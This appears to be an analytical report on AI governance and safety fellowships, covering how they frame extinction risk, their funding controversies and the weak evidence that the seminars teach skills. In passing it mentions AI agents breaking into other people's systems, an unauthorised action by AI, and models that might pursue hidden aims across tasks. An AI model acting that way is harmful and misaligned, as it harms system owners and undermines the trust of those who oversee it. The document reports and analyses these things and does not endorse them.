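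BlueDot's zero for 2026 needs the most care to interpret. The third unit compares plans for surviving the arrival of superintelligence, the fourth assumes that an intelligence explosion has begun, and half of the fifth is about whether to halt development. None of these units counts under the rule, because none is mainly about how people might lose control, but all three would lose much of their point if there were no such danger. Counting every session that depends on the prospect of catastrophe would raise the figure from zero to three of the six units. Participants in the 2023 course were led to conclude by the third week that the danger existed, while the 2026 course comes closer to assuming it.

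Stanford students instead read opposing views before the first lecture: the 71 pages of *AI 2027*, the 41 pages of *AI as Normal Technology* and 20 pages by Helen Toner on unresolved debates. That is a lot of reading for a 90-minute class, but it introduces both sides before students have spent a month on either. The course then moves on to fairness, privacy and law, and no later session in the first 16 lectures covers how loss of control might come about. Stanford students are probably more aware than BlueDot participants that serious people disagree about the danger, but they may know less about the plans for dealing with it.

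In ILINA's class on catastrophic risk, participants discuss whether the risk could be overstated, but the texts that lean toward that view, including a conversation between Arvind Narayanan and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, are optional. A participant with several free hours may well read an optional text, but hardly anyone will in a student group that does all its reading in the room and requires no homework.

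### What programmes tell applicants

Applicants see a short course description long before they see a reading list, and it can make a course seem more or less focused on existential risk than it is. BlueDot has toned down its wording while keeping much of the substance. In 2023 it named AI systems in conflict with human interests and AI-assisted bioterrorism. By April 2025, BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* offered to examine "risks posed by increasingly advanced AI systems", though it still mentioned extreme risks further down. The current page describes the subject in neutral terms, as frontier AI and AGI and the decisions that shape how people develop and use them. Yet in the last unit, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*, participants imagine that it is 2030, that an AI catastrophe has happened and that everyone may be dead, and ask themselves what they should have started working on.

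Student groups copy descriptions as well as readings. AISST, at Harvard, says on its website that its fellowship introduces students to "risks from advanced AI", and lists four questions about the pace of progress, misuse and misalignment, audits, and hardware that could stop irresponsible people from building powerful models. The spring 2026 page for CAIAC's *Policy Fellowship*, at Columbia, had almost the same sentence and the same four questions. The content of fellowships with matching descriptions may still differ. Harvard's list gained pages on jobs and market concentration between its two editions, and none of the four questions covers either topic.

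At Brown, the program's description and content changed together. In autumn 2025, BAIST offered a focus on "safety and catastrophic risk prevention" and preparation for a career in AI safety. By spring, it promised to cover safety, regulation and current geopolitics, and to help participants develop "a critical perspective". It had also dropped its session on risks from advanced AI and added one on the Middle East and North Africa.

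GovAI's description of its Washington programme would suit almost any technology-policy course. The seven listed topics include chips, energy and data centres, economic growth, national security, companies' own safety efforts, and regulation in America and abroad. The list doesn't include extinction, catastrophe or loss of control, and GovAI stresses that the programme is bipartisan. Officials could spend the 12 weeks on industrial policy. They could just as well study loss of control under "corporate self-governance efforts" or state regulation, since companies' safety policies and California's law are both largely about catastrophic risks. The syllabus, which GovAI sends to participants before the programme begins, would be a better guide for applicants than the list of topics.

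## Whether an existential-risk framing costs credibility

Organisers who keep extinction out of their course descriptions may have a practical reason. Fellows need credibility with policymakers, such as a committee staff director who will trust their memos, ask for more and return their calls. A newcomer who opens with human extinction could lose that credibility at once, though if fellows never mention it, the office may not learn why many people entered the field.

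### Telling lawmakers plainly

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the strategy of the campaign group ControlAI, thinks such caution has done great damage. In *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most politicians have never heard the extinction argument, rather than having heard and rejected it, because policy organisations kept choosing approaches that seemed cleverer than telling them. Alfour accepts that each alternative is defensible on its own, but argues that together they delayed the warning to the public and its representatives by ten years, by which time companies were already racing.

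ControlAI first gets a politician's attention, usually with a cold email. It then explains superintelligence and the risk of extinction, persuades the politician, and finds something that politician can do. Alfour considers persuasion the easiest step because lawmakers also want to live. Policy experts had warned that extinction and binding regulation were outside the "Overton window", the range of ideas politicians can discuss without seeming extreme. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 backed its campaign.

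Alfour also credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, one on extinction risk and the other on a possible moratorium on superintelligence. The Lords had been much less receptive not long before. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024), a Lords committee found apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and didn't want them to distract policymakers, though it would not rule out catastrophe.

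Readers of Alfour's essay disputed how much the 112 names prove. One counted only 35 MPs among them, about 5% of the 650 in the House of Commons. The others sit in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. A recent motion about chatbot harms had attracted 33 MPs without mentioning extinction. The same reader looked up five signatories and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence.

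The statement reports that scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority, adds that superintelligent systems would compromise national security, and calls for binding regulation. A politician could sign it without expecting extinction. The campaign is therefore good evidence that lawmakers will listen to the extinction argument and sign a statement that cites it. It is much weaker evidence that they will give up time or votes for it, and it can't show how the same lawmakers would have responded to a milder briefing.

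Alfour has another argument, which would hold even if the campaign had failed. Alfour argues that people who work on AI policy and believe AI could cause extinction are being dishonest unless they make that belief abundantly clear. Wanting to seem respectable doesn't excuse them, because an official who takes their advice is entitled to know what they think is at stake.

Horizon has faced a related complaint from people who worry about existential risk. A forum post, *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled* ("x-risk" means existential risk), warns that many in the field wrongly assume Horizon's people share their concern. A commenter adds that some fellows work against efforts to reduce existential risk. The complaint makes sense for donors who think AI may kill everyone, since they have little reason to fund staff who will tell Congress it won't. But the evidence is thin.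 It consists of private conversations, including one with a single fellow a couple of years earlier, and the post's author later added that other people had reported different experiences.

One reply in that discussion proposes a better test, since almost anyone can say they care about existential risk. Supporters should ask what a fellow would tell a senator who wanted to know the most important things about AI, and whether the fellow could discuss *AI 2027* with a staffer for 15 minutes without running out of things to say. The answers would show how well fellows know the subject, whether or not they believe the risk is real.

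### Serving the host

Horizon believes a training body should have no policy agenda. It told the conservative Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows span the ideological spectrum and that their host organisations decide what they work on. It also says it doesn't screen applicants for their views. In *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon's founder described the work as mainly cultural, because engineers and government hiring managers have different backgrounds and vocabularies and need somebody to introduce them.

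One argument for this restraint is democratic. Voters choose a member of Congress, and the member chooses what the office works on. A donor-paid fellow who arrives with a mission gives the donor a say in that work that nobody voted for. Restraint also makes more offices willing to take fellows. By the Examiner's count, Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and both the conservative Heritage Foundation and the RAND Corporation have taken fellows. A fellow who has earned an office's trust on chip exports can bring up loss of control when it becomes relevant, and the office will probably listen.

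A programme can be neutral about every bill and still influence which dangers an office thinks about, because it chooses which fields to train people in. Horizon trains people in AI and biosecurity rather than housing because somebody decided that those fields needed the help. That choice doesn't dictate what fellows conclude, just as a course on nuclear weapons doesn't turn its students into supporters of disarmament.

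### Who pays the fellows

In October 2023, Politico published an investigation of Horizon's funding. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, summarised the central charge: Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with billionaire backers and ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was covertly gaining influence by paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards distant risks and towards licensing rules that protect the leading companies. Open Philanthropy replied that rules limited to frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups, which is true as long as the definition of a frontier model stays narrow.

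According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Moskovitz has identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

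As evidence of influence, the Examiner cites Horizon's own profiles of two fellows, which mention work on chip export controls, a policy many effective altruists favour. It also points to Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a fellow and introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. National security hawks support export controls for their own reasons, so Banks might well have introduced the bill anyway.

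Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies that matter to their funder, and he describes them as staff whom the AI industry has inserted into Congress. That description fits export controls badly, because they cost chip companies sales, although an American AI laboratory could gain if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips. But the funder did have a financial tie to the industry. Moskovitz owned a stake in Anthropic reportedly worth about $500 million and moved it to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. He no longer profits personally, but a charity that holds the shares still gains if Anthropic's value rises. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving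 the same year.

Horizon replies that hosts direct the work, which answers the charge that donors give fellows orders. It doesn't answer the concern about selection, since an organisation that recruits people who already agree with it doesn't need to tell them what to think. Horizon also says it ignores applicants' views, which would answer that concern if outsiders could check it. Criticism from both sides gives this statement some support, because a group with mixed views would attract both complaints. The Examiner acknowledges that some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI, and people who worry about extinction complain that Horizon's fellows don't worry enough. Horizon could settle much of this by anonymously surveying each cohort's opinions before the training and again after the placement.

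In 2023, critics accused Horizon of hidden influence. That charge would have been harder to make against a programme that was open about its first funder's belief that AI could end humanity and said its fellows might disagree, though it would have faced other criticism.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Other critics object to the framing itself, even when a programme is open about using it. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decision-making, compares AI companies with tobacco companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). Cigarette companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies use a new tactic of warning about enormous future harm, which makes present harm look small and makes the companies look like the only people able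 to control their creations.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly a sequence of events. Documents from the American government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 listed risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023, some executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement on extinction. In September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement's words in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had helped design in the United States. A few months after that, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

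The order of events fits the accusation, but it doesn't show that talk of extinction caused the retreat. Legislators also added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act, and those rules bind the companies that had supposedly used such talk to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives secretly agreed on a plan, and thinks it more likely that they saw the story worked and kept telling it. If so, a fellow who sincerely repeats the story could still help the companies.

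*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects complaints from both sides. Researchers who study bias, surveillance and labour argue that concern about extinction takes up the time of regulators, funders and students while AI is already harming people. Some add that comfortable people worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them. People who worry about extinction complain that critics call them alarmists, or their views a religion, instead of answering their arguments. Bristow and colleagues also find that both camps distrust companies' promises, want enforceable rules and support many of the same policies.

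Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), they ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could cause and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

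Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

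This is strong evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, written from the side that fears extinction, overstates the evidence by treating it as a refutation of the distraction argument. The experiments measured opinions right after people had read a few headlines, while the critics' complaint is mostly about institutions, which have limited time and money. A committee with four hearings left this year can't add a fifth just because its members have become more worried about everything. To test that version of the argument, researchers could count hearings, witnesses and grants on discrimination or surveillance before and after extinction entered the debate in 2023, and compare the changes with those in subjects that AI did not affect.

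### What moves the public and what moves an office

People can believe a warning without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025 using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each person therefore saw each theme about ten times.

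The jobs framing scored highest on average, and the children framing also did very well. Existential risk came last. It ranked worst or second-worst in most groups, though 18-to-24-year-olds placed it fourth of the six. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and struggle to connect an AI takeover with anything in their own lives. The team's own experience was different, since they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

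The method ranks messages against each other, so a message that came last might still persuade people who hear it alone. With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message can also lower a whole theme's score. Mental health, for example, scored badly largely because of one line about an AI therapist. Still, messages about weapons of mass destruction, which could kill on a similar scale, did better than messages about extinction, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People may be put off more by being unable to picture how a disaster would happen than by its size.

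Neither experiment measures a fellow's standing with policy professionals. Survey participants read an anonymous message once and never meet its author. A legislative director sees the same fellow every day, knows who pays the fellow's salary, and can ask how the disaster would happen, why the fellow believes it and what the member should do about it. The fellow also wants the director to rely on the next memo, which is a different outcome from the signature a campaigner wants. A message about children might win a petition but make an expert on AI models seem evasive in a meeting about those models. A message about extinction could fail to move the public but hold the attention of a defence committee whose members consider nuclear war as part of their job.

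### September 2026

Members of Congress were talking about catastrophe before 2026. *Congress Asks Better Questions* recounts a 2025 House hearing, meant to be about competition with China, at which the committee's senior Democrat played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of AI breaking loose from human control. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes South Dakota Republican Dusty Johnson telling a witness that the testimony had probably terrified many committee members.

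Members of Congress who took AGI seriously were still a small minority in January 2026. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a blog post published that month, found about 20 of them, and no substantial statements on AI from 151 other members. The blogger had one AI model research every member's public statements and another score them. The post names ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent. Most of the Democrats were worried about safety, while six of the Republicans spoke mainly or only about losing a race with China. The blogger acknowledges that AI-generated scores are noisy, but the quotations give a fair idea of the range of views. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, argued that Congress can't ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction.

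In September 2026, existential risk from AI became a central political issue within about ten days. On 3 September, Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, the first prominent American politician to do so, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The following week Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, warned that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Common Dreams reported that a second Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, said developers carry on because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible rivals would get there first. By 11 September, Solender's *Scoop* (2026) was reporting on a letter urging the Speaker of the House to cancel a recess and deal with AI. Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) described growing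 alarm in both parties.

Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was drafting an AI safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Senate leader John Thune. Sources told Gold that it was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027.

This makes it much harder to argue that a fellow who mentions human extinction will sound absurd in Washington, since senators have now discussed the subject on the record. But there is still reason for caution. Cruz described the bill as addressing catastrophic risks from "biological or nuclear threats", which are familiar dangers that could obviously cause mass death, and did not mention AI escaping human control. Sanders's bill, which Common Dreams says would outlaw systems able to overthrow governments or resist shutdown, is much closer to the argument in the seminars, and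 it comes from the left. A fellow in a Republican office who talks about superintelligence now risks sounding like an ally of Sanders, which was hardly a problem when nobody in Congress discussed the subject.

Some of the audience also stayed hostile. Pentagon officials dismissed the warnings as another round of panic about data centres, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). Later that month, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that some Republicans in Congress saw the apocalyptic warnings as an attempt by AI companies to make money. Like AlgorithmWatch, at the other end of politics, they distrusted the people giving the warning more than the idea. A fellow with no link to an AI company might therefore get a better hearing than Anthropic's staff did, though perhaps not if a donor with Anthropic shares funds the fellow's salary.

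The events are weak evidence about whether fellows' earlier caution was a mistake. Lawmakers reacted to company insiders after a summer in which AI agents broke into other people's systems, and a trainee giving the same warning in 2023 would have had neither inside knowledge nor such incidents to cite. It could also be true, as Alfour might argue, that offices that had already heard the argument were better prepared to act when the incidents came.

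### What would settle the dispute

Bristow and colleagues attribute much of the dispute to disagreement over how likely people are to build AI they can't control. Someone who puts the chance near zero will see an extinction briefing as misinformation, however a fellow presents it. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Readers who accept that figure will think a briefing that omits it fails to disclose a serious risk.

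A bad enough outcome deserves attention even when it is unlikely. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) applies this principle in reply to a *Nature* editorial calling for an end to talk of an AI doomsday. A sceptic can fairly answer that the same principle would put any imaginable disaster on the agenda, so believers have to show that this one is more than imaginable.

People have to judge these risks before decisive evidence arrives. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, points out that some of the field's concerns may only prove right or wrong in the future, which leaves little feedback on whether its strategies work. Partial evidence could still change minds on both sides. If new models kept pursuing the same hidden aim across unrelated tasks, and did so more as they became more capable, sceptics would find that hard to explain. Believers should lower their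 estimates of the risk if better training steadily removed that behaviour and the kind of unauthorised action seen in July. Facilitators could have participants write down what they expect from the next generation of models and review their predictions a year later.

Researchers could more easily test whether offices punish candour. The same person could brief randomly chosen offices on an incident-reporting bill and make the same request each time, opening half the briefings with extinction and half with the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers would then record which offices agreed to a second meeting, asked for draft text or recommended the briefer to a colleague, and check again six months later. Congress, with only 535 members, is too small for this test. If 30% of offices normally agreed to a second meeting, reliably detecting a drop to 20% would require almost 300 offices in each group.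 The 50 state legislatures have more than 7,000 members between them, and states have passed the laws on reporting AI incidents. Researchers would need to separate the results by party and by who gave the briefing, because talking about extinction may damage a 24-year-old's credibility more than a Nobel laureate's.

The remaining disagreement is over whether a softer framing misleads people. Before its current campaign, ControlAI ran one against deepfakes. A critic responding to Alfour called that campaign misleading and suspected that ControlAI's real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denies that it misled anyone and argues that its claims about fraud and sexual abuse hold up on their own. But the exchange shows that a softer framing can also damage credibility, because people who discover an unstated motive may distrust even sound arguments. Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy of mobilising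 people over jobs and children carries the same risk if the organisers mainly care about extinction and don't say so.

Neutral descriptions of a programme could mislead both participants and hosts. A student who applies for a course on "advanced AI" and finds that most of it assumes a catastrophe is possible has lost some evenings and can leave. An office that takes on a free member of staff without knowing the donor's aims may let that person draft its bills. Organisers could find out whether this happens by showing both groups the syllabus and the list of funders, then asking whether they would have decided differently. If hardly anyone would have, the descriptions are ordinary tact, but if a third of the hosts would have refused the fellow, the programme was hiding something that mattered to them.

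Surveys can't settle how much people should disclose to an audience that hasn't asked. Alfour thinks people who believe in extinction risk must say so unprompted. Horizon's position implies that fellows should do good work for their hosts and answer questions honestly, but may keep their private opinions to themselves, as civil servants do. The duties to disclose and to serve the host conflict less for a programme than for an individual, because a programme can publish its syllabus, its donors and its founders' reasons for starting it, and still send fellows to work on whatever their hosts choose.

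## Whether the seminars build the skills they aim at

Applicants and hosts expect a programme to make people better at policy work, however it describes itself. To find out whether a seminar improves memo writing, organisers could collect a memo from each participant in the first week and another on a similar problem in the last. They would remove the names and dates, shuffle the memos and have an experienced congressional staffer mark them all. They could test knowledge the same way.

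Higher marks at the end of the course would show that participants had improved, but they might have learned from their jobs or the news. To find out whether the course caused the improvement, organisers need to compare participants with similar people who did not take it. A programme with more good applicants than places can choose among them by lottery, then test both those it admitted and those it turned away. One that selects the best applicants can compare the lowest-ranked people it admitted with the highest-ranked people it turned away, who should be almost equally able.

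### What programmes measure

BlueDot publishes detailed results, mostly for its technical course on alignment. BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* reports that at the start of 2023 it was not tracking attendance and didn't know whether participants did the reading. It now records both. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) measures the course by attendance, ratings of the readings, how well participants felt they understood the material, and finished projects. By the eighth session, 67% of participants were still attending. Half submitted a project, up from 36% on the previous course, and judges rated 56% of those projects as high-quality, up from 42%.

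The project scores are the most useful of these measures, because someone other than the participant judged the work. But BlueDot had changed how it recruited judges, so more generous marking could explain part of the rise. Jones rates the course as okay but not excellent at building skills. Participants picked up knowledge very well, while their sense of which research ideas were worth pursuing mostly went from "poor" to "okay".

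BlueDot also ran an experiment on one part of its teaching. BlueDot Impact's *Is proposal feedback helpful* reports that staff commented on 41 randomly chosen project proposals, while another 40 received only the usual comments from peers and facilitators. Of the projects that participants went on to submit, judges rated 49% as high-quality in the group with staff comments and 60% in the other. The difference was not statistically significant, and with only about 66 finished projects, the test could also have missed a real gain of ten percentage points. Still, the result gave BlueDot a reason to stop using staff time for comments in that form, which a satisfaction survey would not have done.

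General AI literacy courses have had trouble with even simple before-and-after measurement. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes a training course for 13 people, of whom only three took the final test because of a scheduling mistake. In *We Are AI* (2025), participants in a public course rated their understanding of responsible AI at about 4 out of 10 beforehand and about 6 afterwards, yet most still described their grasp of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) also relies on participants' own ratings, and warns that it can't show the teaching caused any gain without a comparison group.

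### Why later jobs say little about teaching

Programmes often report what their graduates do next. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, and TechCongress says that 30 of its 123 fellows became full-time congressional staff. These figures are useful to applicants, but they are poor evidence of how well the programmes teach, because programmes choose people who were likely to do well anyway.

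Suppose 400 people apply for 50 places on a course that teaches nothing. A hundred of them are strong candidates, each with a 50% chance of getting a policy job within a year. The other 300 each have a 10% chance. The selection panel admits 40 strong candidates and ten others.

| Group | Strong candidates | Others | Expected to find a policy job | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 40 | 10 | 20 + 1 = 21 | 42% |
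| Turned away | 60 | 290 | 30 + 29 = 59 | 17% |

The course appears to have more than doubled people's chances. If it were a good course that raised everyone's chance by five percentage points, its graduates would reach 47%, and nobody could tell from that number that five points came from teaching and 25 from selection.

Comparing people just above and just below the admission cut-off would remove most of the selection effect, but small programmes would need to combine several years of results. If eight of the last 20 people admitted found jobs and only four of the first 20 rejected did, the difference could easily be luck. *Scientists' political behaviors are not driven by individual-level government benefits* compared winners of an American research fellowship with applicants who missed out, 408 people in total, and found that winners were no more likely to talk to policymakers about their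 research. That fellowship pays for graduate study and does not teach policy, so the result is not evidence about seminars, but a governance fellowship could copy the method.

BlueDot has also tried another way to separate its own effect from selection. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows 342 people who received offers. 18 were working on AI safety when BlueDot accepted them, and 123 were by early 2024. Of the 105 who had moved into the field, 85 had already said they wanted to. BlueDot credits the course with speeding up those 85 careers, and estimates that the other 20 people would not be in the field without it.

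The 20 amount to 6% of those who received offers, far below the 37% who ended up in the field. The course cost about £440 a student, or roughly £7,500 for each of the 20, which would be cheap if the estimate is right. But the estimate depends on what people wrote in their applications and later remembered in a survey, and it covers two years when the field itself was growing fast.

Even a fair comparison of graduates' jobs would not separate the effect of the teaching from that of everything else a programme provides. A graduate may get an interview through a contact or because the employer trusts the programme's admissions process. BlueDot Impact also offers career-transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000, which could matter more than the readings. TechCongress's figure is more informative in one respect, since many of those 30 people had presumably worked in Congress for months before somebody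 hired them. But it reflects how well they did the job, and the three-week orientation may have contributed little to that.

### GovAI's examination

GovAI sets the strictest conditions of the seminar programmes for listing participation on a résumé. Participants must attend nine of 12 sessions, write a memo or op-ed, and take an interview-based exam.

Attendance shows that a participant was present for at least 18 hours of discussion, but not that they did the three hours of reading beforehand. A participant could also miss both the sessions on state laws and regulation abroad and still qualify. The memo shows that a participant can finish a piece of policy writing, perhaps with a lot of help from colleagues or an AI model. GovAI asks for only one memo, so it has no earlier draft or memo to measure progress against.

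The exam is the best of the three parts, since participants have to explain the material without notes written by somebody else. It can show what they know in December but not how much of it they learned since September, because GovAI admits working officials and think-tank researchers, some of whom could probably have passed in the first week. Participants who don't care about the résumé line can also skip the exam, so a high pass rate might only mean that the less confident ones didn't take it.

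GovAI could fix much of this cheaply by interviewing a random half of each cohort in the first week, recording those interviews and the final ones, and having an outsider score the recordings without knowing when each took place. Because GovAI mixes junior and senior participants, the results might also show whether newcomers gain more than people who already work on technology policy.

### Learning by discussion

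BlueDot Impact prefers discussion to lectures because it wants its groups to clear up confusion, argue about opinions, form relationships and hold each other to doing the reading. Participants mostly agree that this works, according to Jones, and several praised an exercise in which people teach a concept to one another. But some found peer comments on projects unhelpful because the others in their group worked on different subjects, and a few thought the discussion in the governance session had become too centred on the United States.

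This feedback comes disproportionately from people who enjoyed the discussions, because a third of participants had stopped attending by the eighth session. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising also believe players learn a good deal, but they are judging something they chose to do, as BlueDot's participants were.

Science policy fellowships also have limited evidence of their effects, though they have placed researchers in government for decades. The largest American scheme, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), dates from 1973. AAAS reports that 88% of its alumni gained lasting professional connections and 84% translate scientific content to address complex problems, but these figures don't show what the alumni would have done without a fellowship. The Rita Allen Foundation's *SciEng Fellowships Report* (2020), which reviewed fellowships for scientists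 and engineers, found that many staff regretted having so little evaluation.

Former fellows mostly describe learning on the job. Two Canadian fellows write in *Engaging Scientists in Science Policy* that they gained practical policy and communication skills by scanning new evidence and contributing to briefs inside a public health agency. A scientist who joined Australia's health department writes in *From Bench to Bureaucracy* about having to learn new acronyms and writing styles. A seminar can prepare people for this work, but an hour of discussion a week gives them little practice at it.

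Stronger evidence comes from two randomised trials of training for officials, neither of them about AI. The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy* (2025) tested a five-day course that prepares British civil servants to teach their colleagues how to evaluate policies. Departments nominated 118 people, and the researchers randomly gave 63 of them a place in July and asked the other 55 to wait. Specialists taught each participant three subjects in the first week, and the participants taught those subjects to one another in the second.

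Afterwards, participants' confidence in delivering training was 0.84 points higher on a five-point scale than that of people still waiting to take part. Participants could also name about eight more people across government whom they would feel comfortable asking for advice, having started with about seven. They scored only three percentage points higher on a knowledge test, a difference that was not statistically significant.

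The gain in knowledge was small partly because the participants already had about two years' experience and the course was mainly about teaching. They also took the final test in silence under an invigilator, while the comparison group answered online and could have looked things up. Still, the gap between confidence and knowledge should worry any fellowship that relies on participants' own ratings. If GovAI or BlueDot measured only confidence and contacts, either could report success when participants had learned very little about AI.

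The second trial is much closer to a seminar, and its results are more encouraging. In *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics*, Sultan Mehmood, Shaheen Naseer and Daniel Chen describe randomly assigning deputy ministers in Pakistan either a self-help book or an introduction to working out cause and effect from data. The officials summarised their book, wrote about how they would use it at work and received grades. The best presented their essays to the others, and everyone then watched lectures by their book's author and discussed them.

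The World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics* reports that officials who had the statistics book rated quantitative evidence 0.9 points higher than the others on a five-point scale after the reading and essays, and 1.5 points higher after the lectures and discussion. Six months later, asked to choose between a computing initiative and a deworming programme, they were willing to spend about $5,000 of public money on causal evidence before deciding. Mehmood (2022), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, adds that their scores in national exams on research methods and public policy rose by 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations, enough to move an average official above roughly 70% to 80% of the comparison group.

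So set reading, graded writing and discussion can change how senior officials think, and the change can last for months. We can't tell from the trial how much the discussion contributed, because it was combined with lectures. The officials also had stronger incentives than most AI fellows, since their grades affected future postings, and they were learning a settled method. Examiners have no such method for marking an answer on whether Plan A is better than Plan S, but they could check whether a participant knows what each plan depends on.

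### What employers ask for

In October 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was looking for an AI fellow for the Congress that begins in January. He wanted someone with expertise in AI, policy research or national security. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reports that this appears to be the first time a House member has directly recruited someone to work only on AI. In other House offices, AI is one of several subjects a staffer covers.

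The "or" in that list leaves room for someone who knows defence policy well and has recently learned about AI. A 40-hour course could help that sort of person most. But forty hours is one working week, which won't make a newcomer an expert in any of the three fields. The job would also require a lot of technical judgment, because personal staff usually get their technical knowledge from committee staff, and Moran is not on the committees most relevant to major AI bills. The fellow may have to read a system card alone and tell Moran the next day whether to believe it.

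Congressional work also includes much that has nothing to do with AI. In TechCongress' *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*, a staffer who has worked in both chambers divides the job into research and policymaking, meetings with constituents and other interested people, and support for the member. Grantmaking requires some of the same skills. Coefficient Giving asks applicants for AI governance posts to build relationships with varied groups and explain complex issues clearly, and also to investigate possible grants and decide how much to give. In its November 2025 hiring round, it said it was open to people earlier in their careers for one role.

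| What employers want | Who asks for it | How seminars practise it | Evidence that participants improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI and its policy | Moran | Reading and discussion, in every programme | Fairly good: most BlueDot participants interviewed could recall the main ideas |
| Critical thinking | Hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot | Questioning a developer's claims, comparing plans | Weak: impressions from facilitators and interviews |
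| Clear writing | The same managers; Coefficient Giving | One or a few short pieces, often with comments only from peers | Weak: project scores that rose slightly between courses |
| Building relationships | Coefficient Giving, TechCongress | Mixed groups, dinners, introductions | Good for civil servants on the British course; untested for AI fellows |
| Supporting a member of Congress | TechCongress | Hardly at all outside placement fellowships | None |

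Seminars spend most of their time on knowledge, which is easier to teach and test than the other abilities they aim to build. Jones writes that many hiring managers find critical thinking, written communication and good judgment about research ideas missing in people trying to enter AI safety. A programme designed to improve written communication would probably cut some reading and require three memos instead of one.

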